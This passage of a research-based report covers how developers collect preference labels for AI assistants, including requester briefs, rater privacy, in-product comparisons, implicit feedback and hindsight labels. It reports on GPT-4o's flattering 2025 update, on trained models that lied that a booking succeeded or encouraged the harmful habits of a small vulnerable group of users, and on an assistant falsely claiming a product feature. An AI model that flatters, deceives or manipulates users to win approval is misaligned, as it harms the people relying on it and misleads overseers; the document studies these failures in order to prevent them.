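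How raters are asked to judge the answers also matters. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gave five language models a user's history and 403 pairs of answers, in which one answer used the history appropriately and the other didn't. When the models saw both answers together, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they gave the appropriate one a higher score in only 63.0% of pairs and gave both the same score in 35.9%. Human raters may behave differently, but a developer who has paid for histories should probably show raters the answers side by side.

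### A short brief from the requester

The requester can instead write a brief, two or three lines about what a good answer must do, before seeing any answers. For the dinners, the woman might write, "He can't use the oven. He'll only cook if it takes ten minutes." The rater then knows the decisive facts without reading about her father's health or last month's conversations. Raters can also apply the brief to next year's model without contacting her again, whereas a requester label covers only the answers she compared.

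The closest evidence comes from Malaviya and colleagues, who added context to vague requests as follow-up questions with answers. This raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points and sometimes changed which of two models ranked higher. A language model had made up the context, so the result shows that raters agree more with each other when they have the same facts, but not that they agree more with the person who asked.

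*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) compared a language model's judgments with those of the users themselves, though with only five users, in role-playing chats. The model judged replies by either general rules or rules fitted to each user, and it also saw the user's next message. It put a user's ratings in the right order 61.3% of the time with the fitted rules and 50.7% with the general rules, where guessing would give 50%. The result for individual users ranged from 53% to 74%. Without the next message, the fitted rules scored 55.1%, so showing raters the requester's reaction seems worthwhile. But requesters react only to the answer they received, and raters comparing it with a new answer may read too much into a "thanks".

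A brief contains only what the requester knows and thinks to mention. The man whose mother hit her head wouldn't mention her blood thinner, because he didn't know it mattered. For health questions, clinicians could write a short form that asks about medicines and past operations. Briefs can also pass on the requester's bias. If the woman with the wedding writes that a good answer must say her sister was cruel, raters who follow the brief will reward answers that say so. The form should ask for facts and limits, such as her budget, and not for a verdict on her sister.

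### What raters may see

People who let a company train on their messages have not necessarily agreed to let a contractor read about their illnesses. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants chose to donate their histories and were paid. A program on their own computers removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload, and a model then did nearly all the reading. A developer who wants people to rate answers with histories attached is asking users for more than that study did, and should say so when asking for consent.

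Removing names isn't enough to keep requesters anonymous. Aisha is fictional, but suppose a real profile described a 17-year-old in Detroit who babysits on weekends, lives with her mother and two younger siblings, and has recently recovered from anorexia. A classmate's parent who worked as a rater might recognize her.

Histories also contain information about people who never agreed to share it. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, 11% of the health conversations women had in Nigeria and 9% in Pakistan were about a dependent. A mother can agree to share her messages, but a rater who reads them also learns about her child's illness.

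The best protection is probably to show raters fewer facts. The annotators in the WildChat study considered only about 20% of the listed facts relevant to a given request, so raters could do without most of a profile. But it is hard to choose the right facts automatically. Language models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant. A small model trained on the annotators' choices came closer to those choices but still missed about a third of the facts they had marked, which in Aisha's case could include her anorexia.

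It is safer to let requesters see and shorten the exact text that raters will read. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that expire or stay on the user's device, and a developer could at least delete the rater's copy once the rater has submitted the label. Raters need some protection too, since a requester's history may contain abuse or suicidal thoughts. They should be able to decline to read it without losing pay.

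Some people will refuse or will remove the most personal facts, as Google's assessors may have done when they chose which searches to submit. The remaining requests will be less sensitive than those the assistant actually gets. Invented profiles like Kempermann and colleagues' can partly make up for this without exposing anyone's private information. Raters can use them to check whether an answer would be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, but not to learn which answer a particular requester would have preferred.

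## Collecting labels from the people who asked

To learn which answer a requester would have preferred, a developer has to ask that person or watch what they do next. Asking gives clearer labels but far fewer of them. Either way, the developer also needs to know why people wrote their requests, because someone who is trying out a model may not care whether the answer works.

### Paying people to bring their own questions

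For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English speakers to talk to language models and rate the answers in late 2023. They recruited participants born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research, and matched samples from the United Kingdom and the United States to census figures.

1. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave.
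2. They wrote an opening request and received up to four answers from different models.
3. They rated each answer with a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores.
4. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn.
5. At the end, participants rated their reasons for choosing that model and described what an ideal conversation would have looked like.

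This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated answers. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £15,750, or 23 pence per rated answer, before any platform fees. Every rating links to a participant's profile, so a developer can check whose preferences a reward model has learned.

It is less clear how many of the requests came from real needs. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about something important to them or their values, and two about something people in their community disagree on. They wanted disagreement, and these instructions changed what people wrote about. But about two thirds of the conversations started from an assigned theme, and participants had the rest because the study required them. Someone who asks a model about abortion for a study may mostly be checking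 whether it shares their opinion. Some participants probably brought up a real problem at work or at home, but the conversation type doesn't show which ones.

The answers were also unusually short, because Kirk and colleagues told the models to use at most 50 words. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalized training, notes that these were frontier models in 2023, so participants compared answers that a current assistant might not write. The participants were more often white, Western and educated than the world's population.

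What people said in the survey about good AI behavior correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task's design may partly explain this. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a general questionnaire can replace labels on actual responses.

A developer who wants real needs can ask participants for requests from their own recent history, as Google did with its search assessors.

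### Public sites where visitors compare models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote on which is better. They use the models for free, and the site collects a preference label from the person who wrote the request.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared a collection of about a million Arena conversations with WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. They describe Arena visitors as mainly evaluating models, and WildChat conversations as closer to real needs. The Arena conversations were shorter and included more edge cases and poorly defined tasks. The paper doesn't give the share of requests that were tests, so a developer who uses Arena votes would have to estimate it from a sample.

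Like Anthropic's crowdworkers when they made up requests, a visitor who is testing a model often has no use for the answer. But a visitor who enters a riddle usually knows the solution, so they can judge correctness better than most requesters.

Some visitors may also want a particular model to win. They can recognize its style, or ask it who made it, and then vote for it every time. If two models are equally good and 5% of votes come from people who always choose model A, A wins

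$$0.95 \times 50\% + 5\% = 52.5\%$$

of the votes, however many the site collects. The site can limit how often one person votes and throw out votes where an answer reveals its maker. A developer who wants labels only for training can remove much of the temptation by not publishing a ranking.

### Two answers inside a product

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. These users came for their own purposes, so their requests are more likely to be real, and each label takes only a click. But the choice interrupts people who wanted one answer, and they can get past it fastest by clicking without reading.

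A company can catch careless employees by giving them questions with known answers or by repeating a question. *Users as Annotators* points out that neither check works on users, because the company doesn't control what they type and can't make them judge anything twice. It proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from their choices.

1. Generate the two answers with two different models, one generally stronger than the other.
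2. Estimate μ, the share of pairs on which an attentive person would prefer the stronger model's answer. The paper suggests that engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs for this.
3. Count how often each user chooses the stronger model. Nobody has to read the requests.
4. Give each user an attentiveness η, where 0 means clicking at random and 1 means choosing as an attentive person would. The model of behavior is

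$$P(\text{user chooses the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

5. Estimate how attentiveness varies among users, and then each user's own attentiveness, with an expectation-maximization algorithm.
6. Train only on labels from users who are probably attentive.

The second step matters because the choices alone can't separate μ from η. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly clicking at random (η = 0.2) with μ at 1.

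An expectation-maximization algorithm estimates two unknowns that depend on each other by alternating between them. Here the unknowns are how common careful users are and which users are careful, and the developer could estimate either one if it knew the other. The algorithm starts with a guess at how common careful users are and uses it to calculate each user's probability of being careful. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

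### One careful user and one careless user

Suppose careful users choose the stronger model 80% of the time and careless users 50%. Anna chose it in 8 of 10 comparisons and Ben in 5 of 10. Anna's choices are about 6.9 times as likely to come from a careful user as from a careless one:

$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.5^{10}} \approx 6.9$$

The same calculation for Ben gives about 0.11. The developer first guesses that 80% of users are careful, so the odds before seeing any choices are 4 to 1. Multiplying these by 6.9 gives odds of about 27 to 1 that Anna is careful, or a probability of 96%. The developer then averages Anna's and Ben's probabilities to get the next guess.

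| Round | Guessed share of careful users | Anna is careful | Ben is careful | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% | 30% | 63% |
| 2 | 63% | 92% | 16% | 54% |
| Final | 47.5% | 86% | 9% | 47.5% |

Ten choices are too few for a strict filter. *Users as Annotators* gives 95% certainty as an example cutoff, which Anna would miss. If both users had made 20 choices in the same proportions, her figure would be 98% and Ben's 1%.

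Another user, Clara, reads every answer but likes short ones, which the weaker model writes. She also chooses the stronger model 5 times out of 10, so the algorithm treats her like Ben. The paper assumes in its main analysis that attentive users would all prefer the stronger model equally often, but suggests grouping users or taking their requests into account where this is false. The experts who estimated μ are also outside raters, so their taste affects which requesters count as attentive. A developer should check whom the filter removes before deleting anything. If most of them ask about the same few topics, the filter may be removing a real difference in preferences.

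The published tests used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Attentive users chose according to a reward model, and careless ones chose at random. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They compared training on all the labels with training on labels from the 80% of users ranked most attentive.

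| Source of requests | Simulated users | Win rate over untrained model, all labels | Win rate, filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% careful, 20% careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Mostly fairly careful | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% careful, 20% careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mostly fairly careful | 67% | 68% |

In a further test where both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%. A filter that knew each user's true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. Filtering therefore requires two different models, which means some users get a weaker model's answer as one of their two.

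The method can clearly detect random clicking. But the simulated attentive users all got their preferences from the same reward model, so none of them represented someone like Clara, and the tests don't measure how many people like her a real filter would remove.

### Thumbs, reactions and silence

A thumbs-up takes even less effort than a comparison, but it applies to only one answer, and users may press nothing most of the time. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates what users think of an answer from whether they give any feedback on it. For example, a user who copies an answer usually liked it and had somewhere to paste it, so a user who copies nothing may still have been satisfied.

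Ignoring differences in how often satisfied people press thumbs-up can reverse a comparison. For example, 700 of 1,000 people might like a direct answer, while 800 of another 1,000 might like a reply that first asks a question. If 4% of the satisfied people press thumbs-up on the direct answer and 2% on the question, the direct answer gets 28 thumbs-up and the question gets 16. A developer who knew those percentages could divide by them to recover the 700 and the 800. To learn them, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users what they thought.

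*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Meta, which trained models for AI characters that millions of people use on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying reply but gave one to the final, concrete answer. Models trained to predict this feedback therefore scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. In the ibuprofen example, such a model would score the answer that gives a dose above the one that first asks about ulcers.

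Nie and colleagues found three other biases. People tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattering goodbyes are common. The researchers compare this to the flattery problem OpenAI had identified in ChatGPT. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed a lot between activities, so a model could predict thumbs by recognizing an activity, such as romantic role-play, without judging the reply. The models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

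Meta's team tried to predict five signals: thumbs-up, thumbs-down, a "love" reaction, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It used only thumbs-up and continuation, and only as extra scores when selecting generated replies for training. The main reward came from trained outside annotators, who read the character's description and the conversation and ranked replies by how engaging they were. The conversations came partly from real users.

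Users had more influence over which model Meta released. Before a full release, the company randomly gave some users the new model and others the old one, then compared their activity over seven days. Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, which reduced the depth of users' engagement by 2.9%, even though a reward model trained on user conversations had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning. These tests measure how much people use the characters, which may not reflect how much people benefit from them.

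Some researchers want to avoid depending on clicks altogether. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used people's mouse and eye movements while reading to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction model gave these movements more weight than the length of the answer or which model had written it. The movements could provide information about people who never press a button, but they are ambiguous, since someone may read a paragraph slowly because it is useful or because it is confusing. Many users would also reasonably object to having their eyes tracked.

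### Turning a complaint into a label

Users often explain in their next message what was wrong with an answer. The Meta study *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
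| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages. A developer who used only praise would learn from about one message in 80, while corrections are about 21 times as common.

Jin and colleagues used corrections such as "Could you provide more details?" to make preference pairs. The model rewrites its earlier answer to take the correction into account, and a reward model scores both versions using a summary of the user's past conversations. If the rewrite scores lower than the original, it is discarded. Otherwise, the developer records it as the better answer. For requests without a correction, the model writes 64 answers, and the reward model picks the best and the worst using the same kind of summary. The pairs made this second way contain predictions of what a requester would like, so they aren't requester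 labels.

OpenAI's o3 model compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the correction or the earlier answer, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used both. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewriting, and about 6 percentage points came from what the user had said. Ten people also preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they were judging responses to WildChat users' requests, so theirs were outside labels.

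Filtering with a reward model increased the gain in the o3 comparison from 2.5 points to 23.4. Jin and colleagues explain that real messages include harmful demands and feedback that contradicts the user's own request. But the filter may also remove sincere wishes that are unusual.

Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's before training, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. This adds another complication, because the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers. Someone who complained that ChatGPT's answer was too long might have been happy with Llama's.

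Training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model adds an unnecessary explanation, and the user complains. The researchers show the model this complaint and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. Each token then gets a score:

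$$A_i = \ln\frac{P(\text{token } i \mid \text{conversation and next message})}{P(\text{token } i \mid \text{conversation})}$$

If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the score is ln(1/6), or about −1.8, and training makes that token less likely in similar conversations. A token that the complaint makes more likely gets a positive score.

The researchers trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of answer quality, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 and the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9 to 46.1. The smaller model's score on a set of hard math and coding requests fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The source had about 20,000 conversations, but in about 6,000 the user never wrote a second message. Some of those users presumably had what they needed and others gave up, and this method can't use the conversations of either group.

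### A dispute about follow-up messages

Liu and colleagues were less successful with follow-up messages. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, showing it either the request alone or the request and the complaint, and then trained small models on the new answers. The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B with WildChat data.

| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (harder real requests) |
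|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints helped on short questions but hurt on harder ones. A second model, Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern, with a larger drop on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

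They also found that praise is a poor guide. In the Arena logs, requests that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. In many of them, the user was trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it for complying. This praise may have been sincere, but a developer wouldn't want to train on it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual evaluations hide the benefit of feedback. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback pointing to the problem. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained.

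| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge then compared the two revisions. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

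One of Liu and colleagues' results supports this explanation. Their reward model scored the answer that used the user's complaint above the one written from scratch 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time when its input was just the original request. A judge that lacks the complaint marks an answer down for meeting a need that the original request didn't mention. But even when the complaint was included, the answer that used it did no better than the one written from scratch, so missing context can't be the whole explanation.

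The figures for real complaints are also less certain than for planted errors. An AI model decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and people who checked a sample agreed with it only modestly (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). Revisions written with access to the complaint are also almost certain to address it more often. None of these studies of follow-up messages asked the people who had complained which answer they preferred.

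Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of complaints that would apply to anyone who sent the same request. They excluded cases like a person who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This is sensible when training a general model, since most people who ask for pasta don't want it vegan. But the excluded complaints are more useful for studying hidden context, because they contain facts that an outside rater could not have known. A developer can keep those labels if it adds the missing fact ("vegan") to the reward model's input.

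### Reaching people who don't respond

Users who answer a request for feedback may differ from those who ignore it, and getting feedback from more volunteers doesn't correct for this. It is more useful to choose at random whom to ask and then offer payment for feedback to some of the people who didn't reply.

For example, a developer invites 10,000 randomly chosen users to compare two answers. Only 300 respond, and 60% of them prefer answers from assistant A. The developer then offers payment to a random sample of the other 9,700, and 150 take part, of whom 45% prefer A. The estimate for all 10,000 is

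$$0.03 \times 60\% + 0.97 \times 45\% \approx 45\%$$

with a margin of error of about 8 points. The 300 volunteers hardly affect the result, because they represent only 3% of users. The estimate still assumes that the 150 resemble everyone else who stayed silent, including those who refused the money. That seems likelier if most of the people who got the offer accepted it.

As with health questions, someone else has to check the facts that requesters can't. The developer should first remove answers with known errors, then ask requesters which of the remaining answers fits their situation. If a driver asks for a letter appealing a parking fine, someone who knows the local rules can check the deadline given in each draft, and the driver can say which draft describes what happened.

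Privacy is a harder problem, because users may hold back their most personal requests and companies remove others. Meta, for instance, filters out conversations that could identify someone before its annotators see them. But a requester can choose between two answers without anyone else reading the request. The product can record the choice and a broad topic such as "money", and ask separately for permission to keep the text. A label without its text can't train a reward model, but it can count in a comparison between two assistants. The developer can then see whether people who keep their requests private choose differently from people who share them.

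### Planning a first collection

A first collection should focus on requests where the better answer depends on the requester's circumstances and the requester can recognize it by reading. Messages the requester is about to send are a good place to start, because the requester knows the recipient and will be sending the words under their own name. Everyday plans and explanations also fit. An outside rater can tell whether a week of dinners is healthy but not whether the requester's children will eat them, and only the learner knows which explanation made sense to them.

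Collecting labels from requesters is less urgent for math proofs and code that comes with tests, since outside raters can judge those answers. It is also less urgent for arguments with family and partners, because requesters tend to prefer answers that take their side.

1. Recruit about 300 people who already use an assistant, and ask each for up to four requests from the past week that they still need answered. At PRISM's rate of pay, 45 minutes each would cost about £2,000.
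2. Before showing any answers, ask what they plan to do with the answer. This helps to separate real needs from tests of the model, and the developer can set the tests aside.
3. Have someone check both answers for errors, then show them in random order without naming the models.
4. Ask which answer they would use, and allow "neither". Then ask what in their situation decided it. If someone writes "my landlord is also my uncle", the developer has found hidden context that it can give to outside raters and to the reward model.
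5. Have outside raters judge the same pairs, and ask some requesters to judge theirs again a few days later.
6. Keep a fifth of the people, with all their labels, out of training. A reward model tested on people it has already learned from will look better than it is.
7. Offer the same kinds of comparison to randomly chosen users inside the product, to see whether the paid group's choices are typical.

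Even if everyone brought four requests, this would give only 1,200 comparisons, which is probably too few to train a good reward model from scratch but enough to show which kinds of request are worth spending more on. If outside raters prefer the same explanations as requesters but different messages, the developer can keep using outside raters for explanations and pay requesters to judge messages.

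## Asking requesters again after they have acted on the answer

A tenant who compares two drafts of a letter to her landlord knows her own situation, but she hasn't sent either draft yet. Her choice is an immediate label, which she gives when she reads the drafts. A follow-up label would come after she has sent a letter and seen what the landlord does. Immediate labels take seconds to collect, so developers rely on them heavily. In 2025, OpenAI described how relying on them can go wrong.

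### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs-up reward probably amplified the shift toward flattery. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes.

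OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The new version generally did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. That trial looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so it partly measured the same immediate approval that the update had trained the model to win. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

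By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the second post, it promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and block releases over behavior problems even when user trials look good. Neither post explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

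Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still finds the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right, since a developer can investigate the answers people dislike without rewarding every answer they like.

Flattery remains a problem for other developers too. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. It found flattery in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026.

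### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested what happens when a model is trained only for user approval. They trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant's attempt to book a trip failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the failure, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real traveler would discover the failure long after rating the conversation, possibly at the airport.

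In another setting, most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, while a minority rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information. It encouraged their habits and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This would barely show in an average rating, and the model scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

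The researchers had limited success preventing such behavior. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and started talking people out of booking.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behavior. They acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic, because simulated users who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results are good evidence that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of users, but they don't show how many real people would reward harmful answers.

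### Showing raters the consequences first

People who rate advice before using it are partly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose removing this influence by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

1. The assistant answers a request.
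2. A language model plays the requester and decides what to do.
3. A "world model", which can be another language model, works out what happens next. It should not see the assistant's answer, so that false claims in the answer can't affect the outcome.
4. The rater sees the conversation and the outcome, and then labels the answer.

Let s be a possible state of the world, d_a what the requester does after reading answer a, and U the benefit. An immediate label depends on b(s|a), how likely the requester thinks each state is after reading the answer. A hindsight label depends on p(s), how likely the world model thinks it is:

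$$V_{\text{now}}(a)=\sum_s b(s\mid a)\,U(s,d_a), \qquad V_{\text{later}}(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,U(s,d_a)$$

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying an 8K television at the best price is worth 1, buying a television without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop has no 8K televisions, but the assistant claims that one model has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure that this is true. At that moment, the false answer has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 to the customer. An honest answer is worth 0, because the customer would buy nothing. A world model that looks up the television's features gives the false answer −1 and the honest answer 0, so the honest answer is now preferred.

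Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. Each conversation involved three products, and the assistant could see each product's price and eight features, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, the world model and the rater, and the researchers trained the assistant on 10,000 comparisons. Satisfaction rose during training on immediate labels, but the real benefit to customers fell below zero. Both rose during training on hindsight labels. When a customer asked about 8K resolution, the assistant trained on immediate labels falsely claimed that two of the products had it, while the one trained on hindsight labels said that none did.

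The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirements, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
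| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the first ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. Those ratings correlated significantly with real benefit only for the assistant that was not trained on immediate labels. Immediate labels may therefore be more useful once an assistant has stopped making false claims.

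The participants were shopping for products that the researchers had told them to want, and the outcome they saw was a correct statement about the product. This part of the study shows that people change their ratings when they learn the facts, but it doesn't test whether a simulated future is accurate. An outside rater with the product list could have caught the false claim about 8K without simulating anything.

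The simulated future is the method's weak point, because an assistant can learn to recommend whatever the world model is too optimistic about. If the model predicts that couples who try counseling always make up, answers that recommend counseling will win, including for a woman who is afraid of her husband. This can happen even if, as Liang and colleagues argue, the model's errors give the assistant no reason to deceive because its answer can't change them. The method also has to predict what the requester will do. When Bean and colleagues replaced people with simulated patients, the simulated results were at best weak predictors of real people's results. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages over a long time.

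### What people did with an AI's advice

Asking people what happened avoids the need to simulate it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomized trial with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the United Kingdom. The study is a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In July 2025, participants chose a problem with their health, career or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight versions of the assistant, one for each combination of three choices: whether its instructions emphasized safety, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had personal information about the participant. A ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about hobbies. Everyone filled in ten questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation,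 right after it, and two to three weeks later.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Among those who had discussed a problem, the figure was 77.7% when the assistant had personal information and 73.6% when it didn't. People didn't seem more careful when more was at stake. Those with the most severe problems followed the advice least often, but 62% of them still did.

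Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people crossed the threshold for likely depression or anxiety.

The trial can't show whether the advice was better than no conversation, because the control group also talked to GPT-4o and often got suggestions about their hobbies. Participants reported their own behavior, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had. A separate model also blocked potentially harmful messages, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen.

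The high share of people who acted is encouraging for a developer, because most people can report a result within a few weeks. The well-being scores are less useful. An entire conversation about a problem made so little difference to them that they are unlikely to show which of two answers was better.

Asking whether the advice helped has a different weakness. When Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was the same in the hobby group. People who were already motivated to change something may follow more advice and feel better anyway.

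### Longer trials in 2026

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal matters with a flattering AI every other day. These participants consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than participants with a neutral AI did, and were more inclined to act on the advice. Yet they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions over the three weeks (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. They found no change in how much time people spent with others. A developer who repeatedly asked only "Was this helpful?" would have preferred the flattering AI every time.

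In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information. A later label may therefore differ from an earlier one partly because the person has become used to the assistant. The study measured regret about having shared information with the AI, but not about having followed its advice.

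A trial of Flourish, a well-being app, had more positive results than Luettgau and colleagues' trial of one conversation. It gave some of 486 students at three US institutions access for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list, according to Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025). *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with the app improved in positive emotions but not in negative ones. Their loneliness also fell faster than that of students on the waiting list, who became less lonely too as they settled into the semester. Without the waiting-list group, the entire drop in loneliness would have seemed to be due to the app.

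### Which requests to follow up, and when

Following up with requesters is worthwhile when they are likely to act on the answer, will see a result fairly soon, and couldn't have judged the answer earlier. It isn't suitable for mathematical proofs or potentially dangerous health advice, which experts should check first.

The right time to ask again depends on the request. The developer can ask requesters when they expect to know whether the answer worked, then contact them shortly after that date.

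| Request | When to ask | What the requester knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Dinners for a father who can't use the oven | After a week | Whether he made any of them |
| A letter asking a landlord to fix the heating | When the landlord replies, or after two weeks | Whether the letter worked |
| How to ask for a raise | After the meeting | How the manager reacted |
| Whether to leave a husband | After several months, if at all | How things went after the choice she made |

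The developer should get permission to follow up when the person makes the request, and ask how to contact them. A message that mentions leaving a husband could put a woman in danger if he reads it on her phone.

### What to ask

The first question is whether the requester followed all, part or none of the answer. People who followed none of it can't report how the advice turned out, but their reasons may still be useful. A reason such as "I couldn't afford it" points to a fault in the answer that an outside rater might have missed, though other reasons, such as "the landlord called first", have nothing to do with the answer.

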